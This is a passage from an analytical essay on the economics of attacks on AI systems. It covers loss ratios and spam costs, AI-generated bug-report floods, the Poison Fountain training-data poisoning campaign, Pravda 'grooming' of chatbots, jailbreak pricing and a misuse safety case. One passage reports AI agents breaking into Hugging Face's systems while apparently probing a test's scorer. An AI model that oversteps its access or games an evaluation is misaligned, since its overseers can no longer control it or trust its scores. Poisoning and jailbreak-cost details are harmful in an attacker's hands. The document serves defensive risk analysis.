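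Cheaper attacks also leave a defender less room for error. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states the break-even condition from the defender's side. Attacks stop paying when the share that the defender blocks is greater than

1 − cost of an attack ÷ gain from a successful attack

If a successful attack earns $1,000 and each attempt costs $100, the defender can remove the expected profit by blocking 90% of attempts. If each attempt costs $1, the defender must block 99.9%. Anthropic's first classifiers let through 4.4% of jailbreak attempts. If every attempt had that chance of earning $1,000, attacks would be profitable unless each cost at least $44.

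When blocking nearly every attack is impractical, a defender can reduce how long each successful one lasts. Using a model in which they varied the cost of an attacker's effort over a 64-fold range, Majumdar and Chavan found that a defender facing cheap attacks should spend much of its budget on faster repair. For the cheapest attacks, faster repair shortened break-ins without making them less likely. At higher costs, it also helped deter the attacker.

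### What automation does not make cheaper

Herley would reply that an attack always costs something, and that breaking in is only part of the cost. Suppose a theft costs $100 to carry out and another $400 to turn into money that a bank can't take back. Automating the break-in for $1 reduces the total from $500 to $401. A theft that brings in $450 is now profitable, but one that brings in $300 still isn't, however cheap the break-in becomes. Although an agent can write to potential money mules, it can't stop banks from reversing payments.

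This limit applied even to the smart-contract thefts, where the stolen assets are already a form of money. The agent that exploited the faulty calculator could create extra tokens, but it still had to sell them. Buyers would have paid about $2,500 in October before the price collapsed. The same flaw could have earned nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money in the market.

The need for mules or buyers doesn't limit attacks on AI proxies when the altered score is itself what the attacker wants. An author who fools an AI reviewer benefits directly if the organisers follow its score. A job applicant who gets past screening software gets the interview. A company that lifts its own model up a leaderboard gets publicity as soon as the ranking changes. Someone who gets a dangerous answer past a safety classifier for their own use already has what they wanted, though someone who plans to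 sell the answers still has to find customers. Attackers who use false financial news or hijack assistants also have to make a trade or steal something before they profit.

When an attacker wants the score itself, manipulating the proxy may be almost the only cost, and automation can eliminate most of it. Suppose that a high rank on a leaderboard is worth $5,000 to a small company and would take 5,000 false votes. A person who casts one vote a minute would need 83 hours, which would cost about $8,300, so the company has no reason to cheat. If an agent can cast each vote for 2 cents, the same rank costs $100. The organisers could deter cheating again by requiring something an agent can't produce cheaply. If they accept only ten votes from each verified account, and each account costs $20 to obtain, the company would need to spend $10,000 on 500 accounts, twice what the rank is worth.

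## Convert the attacker's gain into the defender's loss

A leaderboard rank worth $5,000 to the company that cheats for it might cost everyone else $500 or $500,000. The effort cap doesn't measure that loss. To estimate it, we need the loss ratio, and the best-known estimate of one comes from email spam.

### How spam came to cost $100 for each dollar earned

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so spam cost other people about $100 for each dollar of revenue.

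The ratio is so high because sending spam costs almost nothing. According to Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog, a spammer can break even if one message in a million leads to a sale, while a sender of paper junk mail needs about one in 50. Somebody still has to block or delete the other 999,999 spam messages. At 90 billion spam messages a day, revenue of $200 million a year works out to about $6 per million messages. By Rao and Reiley's assumptions, a million messages took up over $400 worth of recipients' time.

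Stop Junk Mail reconstructed that part of the estimate:

90 billion messages a day × 1.2% that get past the filters × 365 days × 5 seconds × $25 an hour ≈ $13.7 billion

The remaining $6.5 billion is for defence, including anti-spam software, extra servers and the staff who run them. Several of these inputs are guesses. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans says the people he asked took about one second to deal with a message, not five. He and Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, both give the spammers' revenue as $300 million. The table shows the effect of these changes.

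| Costs included | Yearly cost | Ratio if revenue is $200 million | Ratio if revenue is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds a message, plus defence | $20.2 billion | 101 | 67 |
| 5 seconds a message, no defence | $13.7 billion | 68 | 46 |
| 1 second a message, plus defence | $9.2 billion | 46 | 31 |
| 1 second a message, no defence | $2.7 billion | 14 | 9 |

Even at the lowest figure, spam cost other people nine times what it earned. The highest figure, 100, is based on an assumption of five seconds per message, which may not apply to other kinds of attack.

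It is also unclear which countries' costs the estimate covers. In their abstract, Rao and Reiley compare American costs with worldwide revenue, which would make the ratio too low because it leaves out everyone else's costs. But their calculation counts all 90 billion messages, and Americans did not receive all the world's spam. In the article itself, in a passage that Hern quotes, they call the $20 billion a worldwide cost. That fits the calculation better, but it values everyone's time at an American wage. If the average recipient's time were worth $10 an hour, the total would fall to about $12 billion and the ratio to 60.

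Stop Junk Mail makes a more basic objection, that it is absurd to suppose people would otherwise earn money in the time it takes to delete spam. If Americans did receive all the spam, each Internet user would spend 22 seconds a day deleting it. Still, that adds up to more than two hours a year, and people value their time even when nobody is paying for it. The same question of how to value small losses arises when an attack makes a chatbot slightly worse for millions of people. A developer that ignores them will miss most of the damage from such an attack, but one that counts every second at full wages can greatly exaggerate the harm from almost any nuisance.

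The comparison with car theft is less certain than the spam figure. Reiley and Rao's working paper of the same name (2012) puts spam's ratio at three times that of car theft, which implies a ratio of about 33 for car theft. Hern's summary of the published article gives car theft a cost of about $10 billion and revenue of about $1 billion, a ratio of about 10. Spam's ratio is therefore between three and ten times that of car theft, depending on the source.

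The working paper also gives the loss per dollar of a spammer's profit, while the published abstract gives it per dollar of revenue. If spammers and merchants kept only a quarter of the $200 million after expenses, the ratio of loss to profit would be 400. One can estimate a loss from either version by multiplying its ratio by the measure of gain it uses.

### Direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence

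Rao and Reiley add the cost of deleting spam to the cost of blocking it. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), separate the two. The UK Ministry of Defence asked for their study after a widely disbelieved report estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year.

Direct losses fall on the victims of a crime, and include stolen money and the time it takes to reset a password. Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. For example, if people stop banking online for fear of fraud, banks have to keep more branches open. Defence costs include filters, policing and the inconvenience of the defences themselves, such as when a spam filter blocks an important message by mistake.

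The same categories apply to attacks on AI. If someone plants false financial news in a chatbot, the direct loss is what people lose by trading on it. The indirect loss is the value other people lose when they stop trusting the chatbot's good answers. The defence cost includes the developer's spending on filters and the harmless requests that an overcautious safety classifier refuses.

Anderson and colleagues found that the balance between these categories depends on the crime. For tax and welfare fraud, defence and enforcement cost much less than the amount stolen. The researchers put payment card fraud in Britain at about $460 million a year, the defences of banks and merchants at $120 million, and business lost through fear of fraud at $2.3 billion, though they mark this last figure as highly uncertain. If the criminals kept everything they took, the loss ratio would be about 6. Newer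 crimes, such as selling fake antivirus software, earned a couple of dollars a year per person in the population, while the indirect and defence costs were at least ten times that.

In their most striking example, a spam network earned its owners $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. The network sent only a third of the spam, so its share of that spending would be about $333 million, or about 120 times what it earned. Using the full $1 billion would overstate the ratio at about 370.

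A follow-up by most of the same researchers, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found that about half of all property crime was now online. The researchers' summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reports that payment fraud had doubled but the overall pattern was much the same. Clayton, who worked on both studies, puts "cybercrime" at 10 cents a person and defence at about $100 a person in his 2020 slides. The ratio of defence to "cybercrime" is therefore 1,000, but using it would be a mistake if the same defences also protect against older frauds that have moved online. Clayton puts those frauds at tens of dollars a person, and including them would bring the ratio below 10.

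Whether to count defence costs as part of the loss depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose attackers gain $100,000 a year from a chatbot, its users lose $300,000, and the developer spends $1 million on filters. Together, users and the developer lose $13 for each dollar attackers gain. But if one more attacker gains $10,000 and the developer doesn't change its filters, the extra loss is only about $30,000, or $3 for each dollar gained. A developer that wants to know how much harm further attacks could do should use the $3 figure.

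It should also leave defence spending out of the earlier limit on total loss (the highest loss ratio multiplied by the total gain) and add it separately, because the attackers' gain does not limit how much a company worried about attacks will spend on filters.

But the $3 is low partly because the filters work. Rao and Reiley calculated that without anti-spam technology, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. As Digitopoly points out, people would give up email before the cost got that high, so spam can destroy at most the value of email. Similarly, the harm from manipulating a chatbot should stop growing once nobody believes it, although by then the developer has lost its product.

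### Ransoms and the victims' other costs

The attacker's gain and the victim's loss are easier to tell apart in ransomware attacks, because the ransom is a known payment. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, a 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. Surnow compares ransoms with the victims' other reported costs, such as disruption, legal fees, recovery and reputational damage, and warns that the reported figures are probably too low.

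Victims face many of these costs whether or not they pay, so a ratio based only on victims who paid is too low. Suppose attackers lock the files of ten companies and cause $20 million of disruption at each. Three companies pay $5 million each, and seven refuse. Counting only the three that paid gives a loss of $75 million against a gain of $15 million, a ratio of 5. Across all ten companies, the loss is $215 million and the gain is still $15 million, a ratio of about 14.

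It is also easy to count a loss twice. Surnow reports that a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, for a total of at least $1.8 billion. But the settlements partly compensate customers for their own losses, so adding those losses to the settlements would count some of the same harm twice. The security improvements are a defence cost, and Equifax might have needed some of them anyway. Depending on the question, Equifax's loss could be a few hundred million dollars or nearly $2 billion.

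Surnow's other large example is the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by North Korean hackers in 2025. The thieves gained what the exchange lost, minus the cost of turning the cryptocurrency into usable money. A theft like this has a loss ratio close to 1 before adding the costs of recovery and lost business. The ratio can't fall much below 1, since the money has to come from somebody. Attacks on AI proxies have no such minimum, because a company that gains a rank or an author who gains an acceptance isn't necessarily taking money from anyone.

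### The flood of machine-written bug reports

Bug bounties have recently attracted AI-assisted behaviour that resembles spam. Only a few people maintain curl, a free tool for transferring data that a great deal of other software uses. From April 2019 they offered rewards for finding security flaws in it. According to Pinggy, the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each.

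In 2025 curl's maintainers began to receive many reports that people had written with language models and apparently not checked. In January 2026 they received seven within 16 hours. ITPro reports that this brought the year's total to 20, and that some described real bugs but none described a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the bug bounties at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which says a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

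The senders risked almost nothing. LWN reports that Stenberg had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning them did little good because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only partly. The maintainers had to read each report because an occasional one might be right. Stenberg described a "serious mental toll" as well as the lost time in an announcement quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*.

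Suppose that a report costs $1 to produce, takes a maintainer an hour to check at $100 an hour, and earns $1,150 if it describes a real flaw. The sender breaks even if only one report in 1,150 is right. At that rate the maintainers would spend $115,000 worth of time for each $1,150 the senders received, a loss ratio of 100. If one report in 100 were right, the ratio would be about 9. (Neither figure includes the reward itself, which buys the maintainers something useful.)

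One possible remedy is a deposit. Rao and Reiley discuss "attention bonds", in which the sender of an email pays the recipient a small sum, which the recipient can return. Stop Junk Mail argues that this would not work for email, because everybody would have to link an email account to a bank account. A deposit might suit bug bounties better, since a programme that pays rewards already needs a way to send people money. With a $20 deposit that the maintainers keep if a report is worthless, and one report in 100 correct, each report would on average cost the sender about $21 and bring in $11.50. The deposit would also put off some honest people who can't spare $20.

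Curl's later experience shows that the loss ratio can change quickly. In March 2026, the project returned to HackerOne, the platform it had previously used to receive reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports have since been more numerous and better. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of April 11, 2026, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, and one of that week's seven described a real security flaw. That share is close to the 15% to 16% given in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post. Nearly every report now shows signs of AI use, according to the same summary. Asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

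If each report still takes an hour to check, finding one flaw among seven reports costs the maintainers $700, less than the average reward they used to pay. But better reports may take longer to check, and the maintainers still have to repair the flaws. The flood of reports was mostly waste and is now useful work, though a few volunteers may not have time to do it. Someone who looked only at the senders' costs would have missed this change, because those costs may hardly have changed.

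### Attackers who are indifferent to the loss

An extortionist cares somewhat about how much the victim could lose, because a company has little reason to pay a ransom larger than the loss it would avoid. Most of the attackers described so far don't care about the size of the victim's loss. A spammer earns nothing from the time people spend deleting messages, and someone who floods a bug bounty gains nothing by tiring out the maintainers.

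An attack in July 2026 shows that an attacker's gain can be unrelated to the defender's loss. AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The research group METR investigated and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, nobody could have estimated Hugging Face's loss from the value of a better test score, because the score would have been worth the same whether the break-in cost the company $1,000 or $10 million.

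This indifference can keep the loss small. An attacker who wants first place on a leaderboard has no reason to keep casting false votes after reaching it, even if more votes would make the whole ranking useless. An author who wants one paper accepted has no use for a method that corrupts every review at the conference. In such cases, the most damage an attacker could do with an exploit is a poor guide to how much they will do.

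But an indifferent attacker also has no reason to avoid side damage. Anderson and colleagues give the example of thieves who steal copper wire from railway signals. The thieves may earn little, while repairs cost tens of thousands and thousands of people face disrupted journeys. Even if the thieves could take the same copper without stopping the trains, they would gain nothing from the extra trouble. Robbers also mostly just want the money. According to figures the paper cites from 2005, British robbers took £109 on average, while the other costs to the victim and society were about £4,500, mostly for distress, which gives a loss ratio of over 40.

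Attackers do have one selfish reason to limit the damage they cause, because damage attracts attention. Anderson and colleagues observe that fraudsters, unlike terrorists, try not to provoke the police into pursuing them. Someone with a reusable jailbreak may be careful for a similar reason, since a conspicuous attack could lead the developer to fix the flaw. But this caution limits only damage that people can see and trace to the attack. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may choose a method whose harm builds up slowly, such as making a chatbot's advice slightly worse, and the total harm may be larger because nobody stops it.

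### Loss for each dollar the attacker spends

The loss ratio requires an estimate of the attacker's gain, which the defender often can't see. The griefing factor avoids this by dividing the loss by what the attack costs the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses it to judge a blockchain's rules for rewarding and fining participants. Some rules let an attacker accept a fine to make other people lose money too. If the attacker gives up $1,000 and the others lose $3,000, the griefing factor is 3.

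For attackers who want a profit, the two measures are connected. Call the loss L, the gain G and the attacker's cost C. An attack pays only if G is at least as large as C, so for any attack that pays

L ÷ G ≤ L ÷ C

The loss ratio can't be higher than the griefing factor. In the bug-bounty example, a $1 report used $100 of a maintainer's time, for a griefing factor of 100. The loss ratio was 100 when the senders just broke even, and about 9 when they made a good profit. The defender can therefore calculate a maximum loss ratio without estimating what the attacker wants. But that maximum rises as attacks become cheaper. If a report cost 1 cent instead of $1, the griefing factor would be 10,000, and someone could profitably send reports that cost the maintainers $10,000 for each dollar earned.

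The loss from the same attack can vary widely, as the earlier leaderboard example shows. A small company spends $100 on 5,000 automated votes and gets a rank worth $5,000. Suppose 40 customers choose its model because of the false rank, and each would have been $50 better off with another model. The loss is $2,000, which gives a griefing factor of 20 and a loss ratio of 0.4. With enough further votes, the company could destroy the leaderboard, which might be worth $1 million to its users, but it has no reason to do so once it has its rank.

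Now suppose that another developer uses the leaderboard's votes as a reward signal. It discovers the false votes after training a model on them, and has to spend $498,000 to clean the data and train again. The total loss rises to $500,000, the griefing factor to 5,000 and the loss ratio to 100, while the attacker's cost and gain stay the same. The attacker may not know that anyone trains on the votes. Even if it did, and could have spared the other developer by spending another $10, it would have had no financial reason to do so.

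The other developer could have avoided nearly all of this loss by checking the votes before training on them. That would have reduced the griefing factor from 5,000 to 20 without making the votes any more expensive to fake or the rank any less valuable, though the developer would have had to pay for the checks.

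## Replace the profit limit when the attacker does not seek profit

A company that wants a leaderboard rank will stop buying false votes once they cost more than the rank is worth. Other attackers want things they can't sell. A government may want foreigners to believe its account of a war, an activist may want to publicise a grievance, and a terrorist may want people to die. These attackers can still be rational, comparing methods, choosing the cheaper one, and giving up if success looks too unlikely. But they don't need the attack to earn back what they spent, because the harm or the message is what they want.

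Herley's condition still applies to attackers who do not seek profit if G includes everything they value. Suppose a saboteur would pay 10 cents for every dollar an AI company loses. An attack that costs the company $10 million is then worth $1 million to the saboteur. If the company grows and the same attack would cost it $20 million, the attack becomes worth $2 million. A thief's gain may not grow with the company's loss, because a thief gains only from what they can steal and sell.

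The earlier limit on total loss, which is the highest loss ratio times the total gain, doesn't help either. The saboteur's loss ratio is 10, and the most they could gain is a tenth of the greatest harm they could do, so the limit is just that greatest harm.

### A limit from the attacker's budget

The alternative is a budget bound, which depends on what the attacker can afford. If B is the attacker's budget and c is the price of a unit of effort, then

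e ≤ B ÷ c

and the damage is at most D(B ÷ c). A saboteur who values an attack at $1 million but has only $1,000 can spend only $1,000. A profit-seeker in the same position could offer backers a share of the proceeds. The saboteur has no proceeds to share, though sympathisers may donate.

The attacker's budget has to include unpaid time. Someone with $100 and 500 free hours can do work that would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. A developer that converts its experts' hours into dollars and then asks who has that much money will underestimate committed volunteers.

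Suppose that 1,000 people want to use an AI model to carry out a destructive attack. 500 of them have $100 each, 400 have $1,000, 90 have $10,000 and 10 have $1 million. If a jailbreak costs $58, all of them can afford it. If it costs $14,000, only ten can. These prices are close to those FAR.AI measured for the weakest and strongest models it tested. The higher price excludes 99% of the attackers, but it would reduce the harm by 99% only if all of them were equally dangerous.

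People with more money usually have more skill, or can hire people who do. The table also includes an invented probability that each attacker would succeed with the model's help.

| Budget | Attackers | Chance of success | Expected successes if a jailbreak costs $58 | Expected successes if it costs $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 400 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 0 |
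| $10,000 | 90 | 1% | 0.9 | 0 |
| $1 million | 10 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 3.35 | 2 |

The expected number of successes falls by only 40%, because the ten attackers who can still pay were responsible for most of the danger.

However, rich attackers may not need the model. Suppose the ten could hire experts and succeed 18% of the time without it, while everyone else would have no chance. The model then adds only two percentage points to each rich attacker's chance, or 0.2 successes in total. Raising the price from $58 to $14,000 cuts the successes the model adds across all 1,000 people from 1.55 to 0.2, which removes 87% of the harm it adds. A developer therefore needs to know what attackers could do both with and without its model.

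The calculation also assumes that attackers act alone. Any two of the 90 people with $10,000 could pool their money to pay for the $14,000 jailbreak. One of the ten might also publish it. A thief would keep it secret to protect the income, but a saboteur who wants to cause as much harm as possible may prefer to publish it, because the other 990 people could then use it for almost nothing. If they all acted before the developer fixed it, the expected number of successes would return to 3.35.

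### Poison Fountain

Some attacks require so little money that almost anyone can take part. Poison Fountain, an anonymous campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted code to crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web for AI training. The news site Futurism quotes the campaign as saying it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which the organisers consider a threat to the human species. One organiser, speaking anonymously, argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, so only weapons are left. The same source said that the members work for major American AI companies.

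According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the campaign draws on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can harm a model, including the finding that about 250 documents can be enough regardless of the model's size. But that finding is about planting a hidden response to a particular trigger, not making a model worse at programming in general.

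Site owners can take part by changing a few settings or installing a free add-on. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, puts hidden links to the corrupted material on every page. By default it also tells crawlers to stay away from the material, so it should affect only those that ignore the instruction. If installation takes half an hour, the owner gives up $50 worth of time at $100 an hour and earns nothing. The effort cap for a gain of $0 is zero hours, so the cap would wrongly predict that nobody takes part.

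The best evidence about the effect comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service, checked a sample by hand, and found mistakes in 66.5% of the code, such as reversed logic or commands that don't exist. They then ran the code through a public filter that developers use to select training data. The filter accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because it checks the code's form and not whether it works.

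Far less of the material seems to have reached the places where developers collect data. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Between January and June 2026, it had saved 14 pages of Poison Fountain's output, all from its developer's own address. The one independent site they could check was not in the archive. The code filter they tested is meant for files from public code repositories, so someone would have to upload the corrupted code there before it could get through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied injected web text more generally in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found that little of it survives filtering, and that larger models keep less of its effect after further training.

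Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, so nobody knows how much damage a given amount would do. We also don't know how AI companies' private filters treat the output. The campaign depends heavily on one person, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum. But that person released 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the site owners.

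A budget bound doesn't help here because anyone who runs a website can afford to join. The number of willing participants limits the campaign, as does the small share of their material that reaches a model. But the campaign could do some damage even if none of that material reaches a model, because screening it out costs money. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether code works and whether factual claims are true, which costs much more than checking a document's form. If testing one file costs a tenth of a cent, testing a billion files costs $1 million. People who want to hurt AI companies might count that expense as a success.

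### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that translate propaganda in bulk for foreign readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, has estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. If automatic translation costs 1 cent an article, translating a year's output costs $36,000, which any government could afford. The sites don't need to sell anything, because the Russian state benefits if people believe what they read. Critics suspect that the articles are also meant to influence AI models, a tactic they call "grooming".

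Researchers disagree about whether it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots often repeated the network's claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and blamed gaps in reliable coverage instead. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for the network's articles in training data in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the British think tank Demos tested claims from a different Russian outlet in July 2026.

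| Investigation | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Asked chatbots about false claims from the network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Put 13 questions to four chatbots, for 416 answers | 5% of answers supported a false claim; 8% cited the network |
| DFRLab | Searched Common Crawl for the network's pages | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier |
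| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien's report | Tested five models in three languages on 50 claims from another outlet | 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate |

The first two results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap these differences explain.

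The 416 answers also come from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. A different set of 13 questions might have given a very different percentage. Neither study measures how often ordinary users encounter these falsehoods. An estimate of the harm would require knowing how many people ask such questions, how many believe the answers, and what they then do.

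Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network when they can find nothing better. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the researchers' own questions about very specific claims. None were responses to the researchers' questions about well-known falsehoods. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of topics.

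But an attacker's pages should also do best where they have no competition, so the pattern fits both explanations. A lack of competition helped the journalist in Schneier's example with his claims about hot dogs. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that this one does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic. The user gets the same answer either way, but the difference matters to whoever has to fix the problem. Reliable reporting can fill a gap that nobody is exploiting, but a deliberate attacker can look for another one.

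We also can't learn much from the citations about where the false answers came from. Based on the study's percentages, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four answers used the network's pages to support a falsehood. The other false answers could have come from other websites or the models' training data, or the models could have made them up.

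DFRLab tested more directly what a model had been trained on by giving a Meta model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word, which is good evidence that it had learned from RT. DFRLab could not run the same test on the Pravda articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

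The lab still concludes that the archived Pravda pages will "almost certainly" distort future models' answers. Its other results make this less certain. Another Russian operation had almost 10,000 pages in Common Crawl in 2023, but the Meta model couldn't reproduce any of the text the lab tried. The archive held only empty pages for a Chinese network's articles, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load them. However, the text of paid press releases on the same sites was archived, and the Meta model reproduced one almost word for word. Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages had been in one monthly collection of 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it, though they could have more influence on subjects that few other pages cover.

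The Demos findings are more recent, but they can't settle the dispute about Pravda because they concern the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. They do show that chatbots can still treat a Russian front organisation as a reliable source, at least when a question repeats one of its claims. The models spread propaganda in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without spreading propaganda but didn't tell the user about the sanctioned source. They rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52%. OpenAI said that the model Demos used had never been part of the public version of ChatGPT and that the company had since retired it.

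None of the four investigations shows that a model has learned anything from Pravda during training, and neither does the network's continued spending. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A business that keeps paying for advertising probably gains customers from it, but the people who run the Pravda sites may be able to keep their jobs by publishing millions of articles, whether or not any chatbot repeats them.

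### Weapons that could kill many people

The case for a budget bound is clearest when attackers want to cause mass deaths. A developer can't wait for a record of such attacks to learn how many would succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate the risk from tests instead. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a chosen level, for a hypothetical developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm.

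Experts first estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how much damage a success would do, how long attackers will keep trying, and how their chance of success rises with time. The yearly risk is

attempts × damage from a success × average chance of success

The developer then hires a red team, people who test a system by attacking it. They try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get past the safeguards. The model adds this time to the time the project would have taken with an unprotected assistant. Some attackers give up during the delay, and others get less done before their patience runs out.

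The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so someone willing to spend 12 months gets as far as they would in six months with an unprotected assistant.

| Time attackers will spend | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance with an unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
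| 6 months | 20 | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The assistant adds 2 successes a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them, on top of the 0.3 that would have happened anyway. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the safeguards reduce the added risk from $2 billion a year to $200 million. The developer can compare that $200 million with the most it is willing to accept.

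The result depends heavily on how patient the attackers are. If the ten most patient were willing to spend two years, they would have the same 10% chance of success that they had after one year without the safeguards, and the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 1.2. A red team can measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, but not how long a fanatic would keep trying, which Clymer and colleagues leave to expert judgement. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can err on the side of caution by choosing values that overstate the risk.

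One of those assumptions is that the number of attempts stays fixed and attempts don't influence each other. It would fail if a successful attack inspired imitators or a published jailbreak attracted people who would not otherwise have tried. The researchers simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, but they assume that it doesn't attract more attackers. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that can fix the flaw or restrict access within one month has enough time. They warn that a month would be too slow if someone could use the jailbreak to cause large-scale harm within days.

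The hypothetical developer also bases a policy on attackers' budgets, buying jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what an amateur might be able to spend. This could keep jailbreaks that are for sale out of amateurs' reach, but it doesn't stop people from giving them away.

The safety case covers only people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In the earlier example, that group includes 990 of the 1,000 attackers but leaves out the ten with $1 million, who accounted for 2 of the 3.35 expected successes. Clymer and colleagues cover people outside the group with a separate claim that the assistant can't add significant risk except by helping amateurs. The developer has to support this claim by testing what the model can do, because the time a red team needs to break the safeguards doesn't show whether it is true.

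*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on protecting AI models from theft, sorts attackers into five categories by what they can commit to one operation, including people, time, money and existing access. The top category covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion, plus equipment and access that the state has built up over decades. That budget would pay for more than 70,000 jailbreaks at $14,000 each, so no plausible price increase would make them unaffordable.

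A state with these resources may not need a jailbreak, because it could steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run its own copy and remove the safeguards. For such an attacker, the relevant cost is that of the jailbreak or the theft, whichever is lower. The dollar figure also understates what a state can do, because an operation's budget doesn't include the spies and equipment the state already has. But $1 billion is the ceiling for a top priority, and even a rich state can have only a few top priorities at a time.

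RAND's categories don't include how likely each kind of attacker is to attack. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same five levels to trade secrets about how to build AI, describes the security a company would probably need against each kind of attacker, but leaves the company to decide which ones to prepare for. A developer could likewise use the categories to state the largest attack budget its safeguards can withstand. To calculate expected harm, it would still need to estimate how many attackers have larger budgets and what they would do.

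### An attacker who waits until there is more to lose

Some attackers who could afford to do damage now may have a reason to wait. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, describes a "suppressive adversary" whose payoff is other people's loss:

payoff = welfare people could have − welfare they actually have

This adversary doesn't steal anything and doesn't care who loses. It simply gains more the further a system falls below its potential.

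In the model, two people can either cooperate or let each other down, and the adversary can influence how much each cares about the other. They always cooperate if they care a great deal and never do if they care very little. Between these is a fragile range, where each cooperates only if they expect the other to. The adversary can make cooperation collapse, spend resources to keep the pair in the fragile range, or do nothing and come back later. It collects its payoff once, when cooperation collapses, so it may prefer to wait if cooperation is becoming more valuable.

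In one of Hirota's examples, a collapse would destroy 4 units of welfare now and 5 units later. If waiting costs nothing and the increase is certain to come in the next period, the adversary should wait as long as it values a payoff in the next period at more than 80% of the same payoff today. Keeping the pair fragile in the meantime costs 0.1 units a period and reduces the cost of the later collapse by 0.2 units. With the example's discount of 5% a period, this is worthwhile only if the increase has more than about a 53% chance of coming in the next period. Otherwise, the adversary should leave the pair alone until a collapse would destroy more.

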